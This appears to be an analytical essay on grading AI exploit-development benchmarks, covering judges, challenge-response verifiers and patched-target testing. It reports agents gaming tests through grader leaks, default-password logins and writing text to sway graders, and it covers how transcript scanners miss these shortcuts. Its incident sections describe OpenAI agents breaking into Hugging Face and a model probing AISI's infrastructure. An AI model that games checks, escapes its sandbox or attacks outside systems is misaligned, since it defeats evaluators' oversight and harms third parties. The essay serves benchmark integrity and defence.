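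For those five models, the Claude judge's known errors would roughly have cancelled out. Even if the humans sided with the Codex judge every time, the resulting error rates would give Mythos Preview a corrected count of about 159. This calculation misses any case where both judges made the same mistake, and it assumes that Mythos Preview's exploits are no harder to judge than the other models'. I would not treat 152 as a better estimate than 157. The correction is more useful for showing that judging errors probably change the count by only a few per cent.

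Other uncertainties are larger than the correction. In a separate experiment with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview had 127 successes after two hours and 204 after six. The two-hour figure is 30 lower than in the main experiment, a difference about six times the size of the correction, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

Judging error is very unlikely to explain Mythos Preview's overall lead over GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview's count would fall to 120 only if the Claude judge accepted about 35% of unrelated exploits, and a judge that bad would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of making two or fewer errors on the audit's 28 negatives. But the comparison has other weaknesses. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions that the other models did not, and it trailed GPT-5.5 on the kernel tasks, with 12 successes to GPT-5.5's 22.

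### Cost, bias and the agent's own record

A judge costs more than a string comparison, but it only has to read the runs that returned a flag. GPT-5.5's attempts cost an average of $34.55 each, or about $31,000 for the whole benchmark, and 210 of them returned a flag. If each verdict cost as much as an average attempt, one judge would add 23% to the total and two would add 47%. The real figure is probably lower, since reading an exploit should take less work than developing one. Judging will cost more as agents improve, because more runs will return a flag. It could also be a much larger share of the total on a cheap benchmark such as SandboxEscapeBench, where many runs cost about a dollar.

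Bias is harder to rule out. GPT-5.5 powered both the Codex judge and one of the agents it judged, and Claude Opus 4.6 likewise powered both the Claude judge and one of the agents. A model may be more likely to accept its own reasoning, or may overlook the same errors as a judge that it overlooked as an agent. The Claude judge rejected 21 of Opus 4.6's 36 flags, which shows no obvious favouritism, but this is weak evidence because nobody knows how many of the 36 deserved rejection.

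Using judges from two companies, with humans to settle disagreements, is a good answer to this objection. Only the Anthropic runs lack this check. Anyone with access to the 262 stored trajectories could fill the gap by running the Codex judge on them.

Verdicts also depend on which model does the judging. If the developer retires that model, nobody can reproduce the verdicts exactly, and a replacement may be stricter or more lenient. Benchmark maintainers who change the judge should therefore rejudge old runs before comparing them with new ones. They should also repeat the human audit for stronger agents, whose exploits may be harder to judge correctly.

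A third objection is that the agent under test writes much of the evidence. Its trajectory includes its account of which bug it is using, and its exploit may contain comments that repeat the claim. An agent that confuses two neighbouring flaws can mislead the judge by accident. Some agents may also write text to influence an AI grader.

The judge can read the exploit itself and the recorded output of each command, which are better evidence than the agent's commentary. One safeguard is to have the judge give a verdict on that material without the commentary, then again with it, and send the case to a human if the verdict changes. Another is to run the exploit against a copy of the target with the intended vulnerability patched. If the exploit still works, it did not need that vulnerability. A failure is less informative, because an exploit can break when the target's memory layout changes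 for unrelated reasons.

Some researchers distrust language-model judges more generally. AI Engineer (2026), in material for its World's Fair conference, reports Brumley's warning that models readily claim to have hacked something without demonstrating it, and concludes that a language model is a poor substitute for checking the actual outcome. ExploitGym mostly avoids this problem because its judge sees only runs with a correct flag, so it can turn a pass into a fail but not the reverse. If the judge accepted everything, the score would equal the number of runs with a correct flag. According to Epoch AI, ExploitBench uses no judge and grades each stage of an exploit by fixed rules.

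### Scores published since May 2026

ExploitGym's success rule appears unchanged since its release in May 2026, but companies that have published scores since then have not always made clear whether they applied the judge.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes an ExploitGym run on its three GPT-5.6 models and doesn't mention a judge that checks the route. The run used a faster connection to the models than customers get, and OpenAI enforced limits of two and six hours before rescaling the reported times to match its public service. A faster model can do more work before time runs out, so these results are not directly comparable with the original ones. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) quotes an August passage in which OpenAI describes the benchmark as a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits.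 That passage doesn't mention a check of the route either.

Two secondary reports give different baselines for what seems to be the same model. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet* puts GPT-5.5 at 25.95% and the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber at 39.5%. Forkast reports 33.7% for GPT-5.6 with six hours per task, up from 15.1%, which is apparently GPT-5.5's score.

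The two GPT-5.5 figures may differ because 25.95% is the share of tasks on which it captured a flag and 15.1% is the share on which it succeeded. Their ratio is 1.72, close to the 1.75 in the original results, where GPT-5.5 captured flags on 23.4% of all tasks and succeeded on 13.4%. The similarity could be a coincidence, since different time limits or settings might also produce such a gap, and neither report states the scoring rule.

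Anthropic also began reporting results on this cyber benchmark in July 2026, with Claude Opus 5. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5. As more companies publish scores, they should give both the number of flags and the number of successes, and name the judge and the time limit. In the original experiment, counting flags instead of successes raises GPT-5.5's score by three quarters for the same runs.

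## The view that the exploit's effect should be tested directly

Instead of using a stored flag or a judge, some designers write a verifier, a program that checks by fixed rules whether an exploit had a specified effect on the target. For example, to test whether an exploit can read any address in memory, the verifier puts a random value at an address it selects and requires the exploit to return that value. This method is called challenge-response verification.

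The random value works like a flag that doesn't exist until the exploit is running, so it can't leak from a supplied disk image, an old snapshot or the agent's practice copy. But an agent that can reach a QEMU monitor or a debugger port, or load its own kernel module, can still answer the challenge without an exploit.

A test of effects also leaks if the agent can produce the effect without going through the target. CVE-Bench had this fault when agents could contact the forbidden server themselves. ddkang reports that an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak reasoner, consistently passed a relatively complex task this way.

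### ExploitBench's 16 abilities

*EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) applies challenge-response verification to 41 known bugs in V8. The agent gets a description of the bug, the patch that fixes it and V8's source code, which it can edit, rebuild and debug. It then submits scripts to a grading tool, which runs them on reference copies of V8 that the agent can't change. The agent can submit any number of scripts within 300 turns.

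The tool grades 16 abilities in five tiers. (Lee and Brumley call them flags, but they are grades, not secret strings.) Each row of the table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each of two models demonstrated at least one of that row's abilities, counting the best result from three runs.

| Tier | What the script has to do | Abilities | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
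| 5 | Run the code that the patch changed | 2 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | Trigger the bug, for example by crashing V8 | 3 | 37 | 27 |
| 3 | Control memory inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 |
| 2 | Read or write memory outside the sandbox, or find addresses that V8 hides | 5 | 21 | 2 |
| 1 | Redirect the processor to a chosen address | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| 1 | Run the attacker's own code | 1 | 18 | 0 |

V8's sandbox is a region of memory meant to contain the damage if a script corrupts the engine. ExploitBench leaves the sandbox on, along with V8's other standard defences.

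A test that only checked for code execution would have given GPT-5.5 zero here, the same as much weaker models. The tiers show that it could often corrupt memory in a controlled way but rarely got out of the sandbox. It did reach code execution on one bug when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, instead of the standard harness.

### One check, step by step

To test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, the harness and the script go through these steps:

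1. The harness starts the vulnerable reference copy of V8 with some extra functions for grading.
2. The agent's script exploits the bug and builds a function that takes an address and returns the number stored there.
3. The script passes this function to the verifier.
4. The verifier sets aside a new page of memory outside the sandbox and writes a random 64-bit number on it.
5. The verifier calls the agent's function with the address of that number.
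6. If the function returns the right number, the verifier reports a pass through a separate channel, not through the script's printed output.
7. The harness runs the script in two more rounds, with new numbers and a new memory layout. The ability counts only if the script passes all three.

A script can't pass by printing a fake success message, because the harness doesn't take the result from the printed output. A script with an address copied from an earlier round fails when the layout changes. A script that guesses has a chance of about 1 in 6 × 10<sup>57</sup>, because it gets one try per round and would need to guess three 64-bit numbers in a row. The grading tool reports only which abilities the agent demonstrated, so the agent learns little else from repeated submissions.

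Ordinary JavaScript can't read a raw memory address. Lee and Brumley also disabled d8's file functions so that a script couldn't read the verifier's secrets from disk.

The main weakness is that the verifier runs inside the program under attack. An exploit that can write anywhere in memory might change the verifier's expected value or send a false result through the separate channel. Lee and Brumley make one of the expected values read-only and search the agents' records afterwards for direct writes to the channel. An agent that can forge a result this way has already exploited V8, so the forgery could get it credit for a higher tier than it reached but couldn't turn a complete failure into a success. Keeping the expected values in a separate process and comparing them there would be safer.

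### The code-execution check

Linux gives every thread a short name. To test for the highest ability, the verifier generates a random 15-character name and lets the script read it. The exploit must then give V8's main thread that name. JavaScript has no function for this, and V8 names only its worker threads, so a match should mean that the exploit made the system call that sets the name. Lee and Brumley also prevent other processes from renaming the thread.

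Since the script can read the name, this check is more like an escape marker than a flag. It relies on the assumption that only a real exploit can rename the thread. That depends on how V8 works, so a designer who adapted the check to another engine would have to verify it again.

The paper also gives a second, incompatible account, in which the exploit reads a name from its environment and prints it. Printed text would be much weaker evidence if the harness accepted it from ordinary output, because any script can print text. The results probably came from the thread-name check, since it matches both the paper's comparison with other benchmarks and the instructions that agents received. But readers can't be certain which check was used to count Mythos Preview's 18 successes.

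### The argument against flag helpers

Lee and Brumley object to the flag helper in ExploitGym's V8 tests because an agent can start it in very different ways. Their three examples are a function meant only for debugging, a configuration with V8's sandbox turned off, and an exploit that redirects a function call to the system library's function for starting programs.

The debugging function is a clear problem because deployed browsers don't have one. It is also a grader leak that a designer can close, as ExploitGym's designers did. Whether to disable the sandbox is a question of how hard the test should be. ExploitGym's main results were obtained with defences turned off, so they are weaker evidence about attacks on real browsers, but changing the helper would not change that.

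The redirected function call is harder to dismiss as a shortcut, since the attacker has to corrupt V8's memory to make it work. Its last step would normally fail in Chrome because a second sandbox, run by the operating system, stops the process that contains V8 from starting other programs. Lee and Brumley's own check may not exclude this kind of exploit either. They write that the check accepts only code that the attacker supplied or assembled from existing fragments, but an exploit could presumably pass it by redirecting a single call to the library function that renames a thread.

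Lee and Brumley concede that the helper suits a benchmark that measures how many bugs lead to any code execution. Their check suits one that measures how close an agent gets to attacking a deployed browser. This division seems right, and it means that figures from one benchmark can't be used to correct figures from the other.

### What ExploitBench's audit caught

Lee and Brumley used a program to search the records of 615 agent runs for signs of cheating. It found 429 submitted scripts that contained a fixed memory address. None of them earned credit, because the addresses changed between rounds. The program also flagged 19 cases of agents looking for information about the grader or trying to gain more privileges, and two attempts to write outside the permitted folder. The container's permissions blocked them.

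These figures show that the random layouts stop a common kind of bad script, but they are less useful as a measure of cheating. An agent may put a fixed address in a script as a placeholder or because it doesn't understand that addresses change, and Lee and Brumley's main example, 0x12345678, looks like a placeholder. The search also covers only eleven categories of suspicious behaviour, so a cheat that its designers didn't anticipate could earn credit and go undetected.

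The audit probably didn't include Mythos Preview. Nine models with three runs on each of 41 bugs would make 1,107 runs. The audit covered 615, which is the total for five models, and the benchmark has five models from companies other than Anthropic.

Lee and Brumley state that they alone conducted all the experiments. However, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran the Claude models, including Mythos Preview, and gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Fixed rules make this verification easier than a judge would, because anyone with the submitted scripts can rerun the same grader on them. But Lee and Brumley have published transcripts only for the publicly available models, so outsiders can't repeat the check for Mythos Preview.

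### KEX-bench's five effects

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests the effects of exploits on operating-system kernels. Its benchmark, KEX-bench, has 45 tasks based on 40 known vulnerabilities, half in Linux and half in Windows. The agent has to produce one of five effects that attackers use as parts of a complete exploit, but it doesn't have to take over the machine.

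The last two columns of the table show how many tasks Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the strongest combination, solved without and with a reference proof of concept (an existing program that demonstrates the flaw).

| Effect | Tasks | What the verifier accepts | Solved without reference | Solved with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the Linux kernel's hidden location | 9 | The kernel's starting address in memory | 6 | 8 |
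| Redirect the Linux kernel | 6 | A crash report in the kernel's log that shows a randomly chosen address | 3 | 5 |
| Read Linux kernel memory | 6 | A random value planted by a special kernel module | 3 | 6 |
| Overwrite Linux kernel memory | 4 | A specified value in a block of memory that the module monitors | 2 | 4 |
| Write to any Windows kernel address | 20 | A random 64-bit value at a kernel address that the verifier picked | 1 | 8 |

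A kernel crash does not show that an exploit achieved the required effect. Without a reference, Opus 4.6 caused a confirmed kernel fault or memory-error report on 21 of the 25 Linux tasks but produced the required effect on only 14. A test that accepted any crash would have recorded 50% more successes.

### How KEX-bench's verifiers could leak

Jang and colleagues take the correct answer from a file in which Linux lists the addresses of its kernel functions. A kernel setting normally hides these addresses from ordinary users. If the setting is wrong, the agent's program can read the answer without exploiting anything. The same address may appear in the kernel's log. A tester should log in with the agent's starting privileges and try to read both the file and the log. Because Windows made its kernel addresses available to ordinary programs, Jang and colleagues did not require agents to find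 them through the vulnerability.

An agent could also guess the address. On standard 64-bit PCs, Linux places the kernel at one of at most 512 positions, and an agent has up to 200 tool calls per Linux task. If every call were a guess against a freshly started target, the chance of at least one correct guess would be

1 − (511/512)<sup>200</sup> ≈ 32%

Jang and colleagues report no agent doing this, and it would leave an obvious pattern in the trajectory. But the calculation shows that a random value can still be too easy to guess. ExploitBench's rule of three successful rounds would solve the problem, because if the location changed each round, guessing would pass all three about once in 134 million attempts.

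To check that an exploit redirected the kernel, the verifier searches the kernel's log for a crash at the chosen address. Linux also logs some crashes of ordinary programs, so the verifier should check that the kernel itself crashed. Otherwise, an agent could get credit for crashing its own program at that address. The designer should also deny the agent's account write access to the log, because an agent with that access could add a false entry.

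**Planted values.** The module creates new random values each time the target starts, so old ones are useless. The agent needs to allocate and free the monitored blocks to arrange memory for the exploit. The module lets it do this but must not let it read or fill them. The values could also appear in crash reports, which typically print the contents of the processor's registers. Each value begins with a known prefix, so an agent that saw one would recognise it. A tester can search everything the agent receives, including logs and error messages, for the current values.

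KEX-bench gives agents debugging tools because kernel exploits are hard to develop without them. On Windows, the verifier uses a debugger to check whether the chosen address holds the right value. But debuggers can normally write memory too, so an agent might use one to put the value there without an exploit.

Jang and colleagues say their tool validates the agent's debugger commands, but they don't list the ones it rejects. Agents can also run commands on the separate virtual machine that hosts the debugger, which might let them bypass the validation. A tester should try to write the value through every tool the agent has, with no exploit running. A stronger solution is to run the finished exploit on a fresh target whose debugger only the verifier can reach.

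One published Linux trajectory suggests that the debugger did not reveal the kernel's location in the scored run. The debugger showed the agent a kernel at its standard, unrandomised address, but the kernel in the scored run was at a different address. The agent used the debugger to calculate the distance between two items in the kernel, then used its exploit to find the kernel's actual location.

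### What the 324 test executions covered

In Appendix D, Jang and colleagues test their four Linux verifiers on 108 cases, running each case three times on a fresh virtual machine:

| Type of case | Cases | Executions | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working exploit | 4 | 12 | Accept |
| A program that does nothing | 20 | 60 | Reject |
| A program that only prints a false success | 20 | 60 | Reject |
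| A program that only triggers the flaw | 20 | 60 | Reject |
| An exploit that uses the wrong address or value | 2 | 6 | Reject |
| An exploit with an old target value, run after a restart | 2 | 6 | Reject |
| A failed build, timeout, ordinary program crash or other fault | 40 | 120 | Reject |

The verifiers gave the correct result in all 324 executions, which is good evidence that they recognise real exploits and reject simple forgeries. The crashes of ordinary programs also test one way the log search could have gone wrong.

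However, Jang and colleagues describe no case in which a program obtains the *correct* answer without exploiting the kernel. For example, a program could read the kernel's address from an unprotected file, or a debugger could write the expected value. A verifier that checks only the final effect will accept these grader leaks. The false-success tests are also unlikely to reveal the guessing problem. Even if all 60 executions had guessed a kernel address at random, there would be an 89% chance that every guess was wrong.

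The 324 correct results also don't establish an error rate. The three executions of each case are near copies, and the designers chose the cases themselves, so they are not a random sample of what agents might try. Jang and colleagues say the results validate the tested Linux paths but don't prove every verifier sound. They did no equivalent testing of the Windows verifier, which grades 20 of the 45 tasks, and agents on those tasks have the most powerful debugging tools.

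### Comparing vulnerable and patched targets

Challenge-response verification tests what an exploit can do, but not which flaw it uses. Lee and Brumley say their checks are aligned with the intended bug by design. This is true of some of the lower-tier checks, which test whether a script runs the patched code or behaves differently on a patched copy of V8. But they describe the memory and code-execution checks as running only on the vulnerable copy.

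ExploitBench also combines the abilities an agent shows in separate submissions, so an agent could get credit for crashing V8 through the intended bug with one script and running code through a substitute vulnerability with another. Each vulnerable copy of V8 dates from just before the intended bug was fixed, so it still contains any bugs that V8's developers found later. Substitute vulnerabilities could therefore inflate ExploitBench's scores, as they inflated ExploitGym's flag counts, although ExploitBench gives agents the patch, which makes the intended bug easier to find.

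Differential testing can detect this. The tester runs the same exploit on two targets that differ only in whether they have the intended vulnerability, then compares the results:

| | Works on the patched target | Fails on the patched target |
|---|---|---|
| **Works on the vulnerable target** | The exploit doesn't need the intended vulnerability. It uses a leak or a substitute vulnerability. | The exploit may use the intended vulnerability, but this is not proof. |
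| **Fails on the vulnerable target** | Something is wrong with the test, or the exploit is unreliable. | There is no evidence of a working exploit. |

In the earlier kernel test, the agent could read the host file that holds the guest's disk. Patching the kernel doesn't protect that file, so the agent's program finds the flag on both the patched and unpatched targets, which reveals the shortcut. An exploit for a different kernel flaw would also work on both.

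Before relying on a success on the patched target, the tester should check that the harness started the patched copy and that the patch works, since developers sometimes fix only part of a problem.

A failure on the patched target has several possible explanations besides the intended vulnerability:

- **The patch moved something.** An exploit for another flaw may rely on addresses that changed when the designer rebuilt the target.
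- **The patch fixed more than one flaw.** The agent may have used a neighbouring flaw that the same change removed.
- **The test setup changed.** If the designer built the patched target separately, it may lack the leak that the agent used on the vulnerable one.
- **The exploit checks for the intended flaw first.** An agent may include a step that triggers the flaw and stops if nothing happens, even though the rest of the exploit doesn't need it.
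- **The exploit is unreliable.** Many kernel exploits work only some of the time.

Repetition helps only with unreliable exploits. A substitute exploit that works 60% of the time has a 40% chance of failing in a single run on the patched target, but only about a 1% chance (0.4<sup>5</sup>) of failing five times in a row.

The designer can make the other failures more informative by keeping the two targets as similar as possible. For example, the designer can build the old and fixed code into the same program, with a switch that selects between them, so that addresses stay the same. The designer can also run a known exploit for an unrelated flaw on both targets. If that exploit works only on the vulnerable target, the patch changed more than it should have. An agent could also try to adapt the failed exploit to the patched target. If it succeeds by changing only a few addresses, the exploit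 probably never needed the intended vulnerability.

ExploitBench includes patched copies of V8, so its maintainers could run the higher-tier checks on them too. That would catch many substitute vulnerabilities with little extra work, though the rebuilt copies would also have different addresses. This would least affect exploits that find addresses while running, which already have an advantage under ExploitBench's random layouts.

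Differential testing can also go wrong at the lower tiers. One of ExploitBench's checks requires a script to crash the vulnerable copy but exit normally from the patched one. In an early version, a script could have passed by calling a function that ended V8 with the same exit code as a crash, but only after recognising the vulnerable copy. Lee and Brumley disabled the function. The check also misses some real successes. Many flaws in V8's compiler produce incorrect code without an immediate crash, so a script can trigger one without causing a difference that the harness detects.

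### Cost, partial effects and faulty verifiers

A verifier takes a lot of work to build, though it runs quickly. An ExploitBench grading call takes a few seconds at most, whereas an agent judge has to read a long trajectory for each captured flag. But Lee and Brumley had to add about 1,000 lines of code to d8, and much of that work applies only to V8. This helps explain why ExploitBench has 41 tasks and KEX-bench has 45, compared with ExploitGym's 898.

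Agents can help build these tasks. Jang and colleagues asked Claude Code to turn existing Linux exploits into tasks that their verifiers could grade. People had created 20 tasks for the 16 vulnerabilities in this experiment. The agent reproduced nine of them and found seven other effects that also passed a verifier. It did worst on tasks that require reading or overwriting kernel memory, reproducing only two of eight. A designer could use an agent to suggest tasks, but would still need an expert to choose and complete them.

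Another limit is that an effect may be only part of an attack. An agent that finds the kernel's location hasn't taken control of the machine, and may not be able to. ExploitBench goes further, but even the highest ability it tests for gives an attacker control of only the process that runs V8, which Cheng and colleagues compare to taking over a browser tab. To control the computer, the attacker would still have to escape the browser's other sandbox.

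Because ExploitBench adds up abilities, an agent can also get credit for reading in one script and writing in another without ever combining them. This helps show where agents get stuck, but the number of complete exploits is more relevant to judging whether a model is dangerous. That number may be slightly low, because the three-round rule gives no credit to an exploit that works only some of the time, and a real attacker may be able to try again.

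Verifiers can also have bugs. Generality Labs' *ExploitBench* is an independent version of the benchmark for the Inspect testing framework. It uses a later, hardened release of the test environments and does not claim to reproduce the original grading exactly. By default, it reports a missing or incomplete grade as an error. Its compatibility mode, like the original, gives a zero to an agent that finishes without submitting anything for grading, which can make a refusal or a technical fault look like a lack of skill.

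Anyone who publishes a score should therefore name the verifier's version, just as they would name the judge in ExploitGym. If the maintainers fix a fault that affected grading, they can run the stored scripts on the new version and correct the old scores. Rescoring can't show how an agent would have done had it known the new rules, because it might have written a different exploit.

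## The view that unintended routes are results to be counted

Most of the designers described so far try to keep unintended routes out of the main score, though they disagree about how to recognise a success. Another view is that these routes are findings too, and that designers who discard them lose some of the most useful information a test produces.

### The case for counting them

An attacker has no reason to prefer the flaw a test's designer picked. If a default password opens the machine, the attacker will use it and save the kernel exploit for a target that needs it. A score that leaves out the easy routes may therefore understate what an agent could do to a real system, where nobody has searched for those routes and closed them.

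Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument. They call exploiting other vulnerabilities "an important capability signal", but exclude it from ExploitGym's main score. An agent that breaks the target through a flaw it wasn't given may have had to find that flaw first, so it may have shown more capability than the task required.

Suppose one agent uses the intended flaw on 10 tasks and other flaws on 40 more, while a second agent uses the intended flaw on 15 tasks and fails the rest. ExploitGym's rule gives the second agent the higher score, but the first is probably more dangerous if it found the other flaws itself. Remembering a published exploit shows much less ability, so anyone who counts substitute vulnerabilities should also record which of them were public before the model's training cutoff.

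An unplanned route can also reveal a weakness in the containment. Marchand and colleagues point out that their easiest tasks resemble mistakes found in developer tools, improvised test harnesses and early versions of agents. A harness for exploitation tests is also a real system and can have the same faults. The model that logged in to SandboxEscapeBench's virtual machine with a default password had found a fault that the designers missed.

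Even a failed attempt at an unintended route can be useful. AISI describes a cyber test that a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and this set off a security alert. The attempt failed, so a score of zero would be correct, but AISI tightened its security afterwards.

### Leaks in one test, targets in another

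Whether a route is unintended depends on what the test measures. In SandboxEscapeBench, an exposed Docker socket, permission to load kernel modules and a privileged container are each the intended escape route in one task. Those tasks test whether an agent can spot a bad container configuration and use it to escape. Any of the three would invalidate a kernel-exploitation test, because the agent could get the flag without exploiting a flaw in the kernel's code.

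In SandboxEscapeBench, Dirty COW is the intended vulnerability in one task and was a substitute for the intended one in another. A reviewer can't tell from the flaw alone whether to count it, so the designer has to write down the permitted routes for each task before the runs start.

The agent also needs to know the rules. SandboxEscapeBench's general instructions allow the agent to do anything necessary to complete the challenge, but its task description tells the agent to use vulnerabilities in the container runtime, the configuration or the kernel. It is unclear whether logging in to the virtual machine with a default password breaks those instructions, so the login is weak evidence that the model was willing to break rules.

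### Search, willingness and exploit development

The main objection to counting leaks is that they require different abilities from exploits. An agent that reads a flag from a disk image has shown that it can search a file and is willing to submit what it finds. The search might take seconds, whereas GPT-5.4 spent over an hour on its V8 exploit, and an agent that can find the flag may be unable to write such an exploit.

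Some leaks take skill to use. One model recalled where to download the login key for SandboxEscapeBench's virtual machines, which is useful knowledge for an attacker. But finding a weakness and exploiting it are separate abilities, and models differ in which one limits them. Marchand and colleagues tested this by giving two models a hint that named each container's weakness. With budgets above about 100,000 tokens, the hint roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5's.

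Willingness to cheat also seems to vary separately from exploitation skill. AISI measured how often models attempted to cheat in its cyber tests and found no clear trend with capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, of the five models, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1% of runs, and Claude Mythos Preview the lowest, at 7.8%. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had nearly three times as many successes as GPT-5.4. Counting shortcuts as successes would narrow that gap for reasons unrelated to exploit development.

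Hamin and Edelman cite researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. These results differ from AISI's, perhaps because cheating is the only way to score on an impossible task.

Hamin and Edelman also argue that loopholes make comparisons unfair by penalising models that keep to the intent of the instructions. They treat a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as important but separate from whether the test measures what it should. A developer might reasonably want to know both, and a combined score would hide them.

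How a test counts cheating attempts can have a very large effect on the score. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR got 11.3 hours by counting cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours by counting them as successes, and 71 hours by discarding them. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because discarding the attempts left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The evaluation did not test exploitation, but exploitation tests also have to choose how to count such attempts.

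### Reporting four categories

Designers can avoid much of this dispute by publishing the categories separately. The table shows hypothetical results for two agents, each run 100 times on the same kernel tasks.

| How the run ended | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Intended exploit | 30 | 38 |
| Substitute vulnerability | 15 | 12 |
| Leak | 20 | 2 |
| Failure | 35 | 48 |

Different totals answer different questions:

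| Total | Agent A | Agent B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended exploits | 30 | 38 | How often can the agent exploit a particular known flaw? |
| Intended exploits and substitute vulnerabilities | 45 | 50 | How often can it break the target through any flaw? |
| All three routes to the flag | 65 | 52 | How often did this setup fail to protect the flag? |
| Leaks | 20 | 2 | How often did the agent get the flag without exploiting the target? |

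A defender who wants to know how urgently to patch one bug needs the first total. Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release usually cares more about the second. The third is useful to a company that plans to run the agent in a similar setup, but it does not measure kernel exploitation. Agent A leads on that total only because it used more leaks.

The first two totals still have a problem, because a leak cuts the attempt short. Agent A might have exploited the kernel in some of its 20 leak runs if the flag had not been so easy to get. For the question about intended exploits, there are three simple ways to treat those runs:

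| Treatment of leaks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30% | 38% |
| Discard them | 37.5% (30 of 80) | 38.8% (38 of 98) |
| Count them as successes | 50% | 40% |

Agent B is clearly ahead in the first row, barely ahead in the second and behind in the third. Discarding the leaks is a fair compromise only if the tasks in the discarded runs were no harder than the others. Agents may take shortcuts mainly when a task is hard, and discarding those runs would then make an agent look better than it is.

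Closing the leak and repeating the affected runs is better. Suppose Agent A then uses the intended flaw in 9 of its 20 repeated runs, and Agent B in 1 of its 2. Both agents now have 39 intended exploits, so the original gap came entirely from the leak. This conclusion assumes that the leak did not affect the other runs. If it might have, for example because an agent spent time looking for it, the designer should repeat every run.

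One open login service could expose the flag in every task, so Agent A's 20 leaks might be a single discovery used 20 times. The designer should also report how many different leaks there were. Substitute vulnerabilities can also repeat across tasks if the targets share code. The leak count depends on the version of the harness as well as the agent, so it will fall when someone repairs the harness, even if the agent hasn't changed.

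Some runs will be hard to classify, such as one where the agent finds the flag through a leak and then builds a working exploit. A simple rule is to classify the run by how the agent first obtained the flag and to note the later exploit separately. Runs that reviewers can't classify should have their own row. Tests that use escape markers also need a row for forged signals.

The failure row can include runs in which the agent tried a shortcut that didn't work. If Agent A tried a default password in 10 of its 35 failures, that would matter to anyone planning to contain it, though it would not change any of the totals above. The designer can separately report the share of all runs with an attempted shortcut, as AISI does.

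Parts of this scheme are already in use. AISI manually reviews transcripts to keep cheating out of its published capability results. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, list the share of CAISI's logs in which cheating produced a successful solution. The highest share was 4.8%, on an internal version of CVE-Bench where models crashed servers without using the intended flaw. ExploitGym's yes-or-no verdicts are less detailed than the four categories.

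### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material and solutions for their tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Jingxuan He, who co-authored ExploitGym, told Doan and Anderson in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that the researchers had expected models to look for shortcuts, but that earlier cheating had stayed within the sandbox and the repositories provided.

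This break-in is the extreme case for the view that unintended routes should be counted. It was strong evidence of ability against real systems and should not be ignored. But it did not show that any agent could exploit the V8 or kernel flaw in its own task, and awarding points for it would reward an attack on a company that had not agreed to take part. The four categories also handle it poorly, because such a run, if it ended with a correct flag, would count as a leak, in the same row as a text search of a disk image. Designers should therefore record whether each route stayed inside the test environment and treat any that did not as a security incident.

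According to METR, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were impossible as set. The o1 model's use of Docker and the attempt to reach AISI's infrastructure also happened on tasks that could not be solved as intended. A high leak count may therefore partly reflect how many broken tasks a benchmark contains. Reporting leaks separately for tasks with a working reference solution would help show how often agents take shortcuts when the task can be solved as intended.

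## How reliably the use of a shortcut can be detected

All four views depend on finding out how an agent got its result, whether during development or after each run. If detection were reliable, the choice between the views would matter much less, because anyone could correct the scores afterwards.

### Reading the trajectory

The trajectory is usually the most informative evidence, since it contains the agent's commands and the output it saw. It is also long, so evaluators often have a language model read it first. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works using scanners, which are prompts that make a model look for one kind of fault. One scanner looked for answers that an agent could get without doing the task, the category closest to a grader leak. It was applied to 1,081 trajectories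 from coding, research, customer-service and security benchmarks, and people checked 333 of them.

| Model running the scanner | Real cases it flagged | Clean trajectories it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% |
| Either of the two | 75% | 20% |

Suppose that 200 runs return a flag and 10 of them used a leak. At GPT-5.4's rates, the scanner would correctly mark 7 of those 10 and wrongly mark about 30 of the other 190. A reviewer would have to read about 37 trajectories to find the seven that used a leak, and the three that the scanner missed would still count toward the score.

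Shortcuts may be even harder to detect in exploitation tests. The scanners wrongly flagged almost all runs of CVE-Bench, the only security benchmark in the comparison, probably because its tasks ask agents to look for information they are not supposed to have. The human reviewers could see the scanners' output while they worked, which may have increased their agreement with the scanners.

The judges that Wang and colleagues used for ExploitGym did much better in their audit, but their task was easier because they were told which flaw the agent was supposed to use. Hamin and Edelman also found that their reviewer models became significantly more reliable when given the intended solution. A designer should therefore give the reviewer the permitted route and ask whether the agent followed it, instead of asking whether anything looks suspicious.

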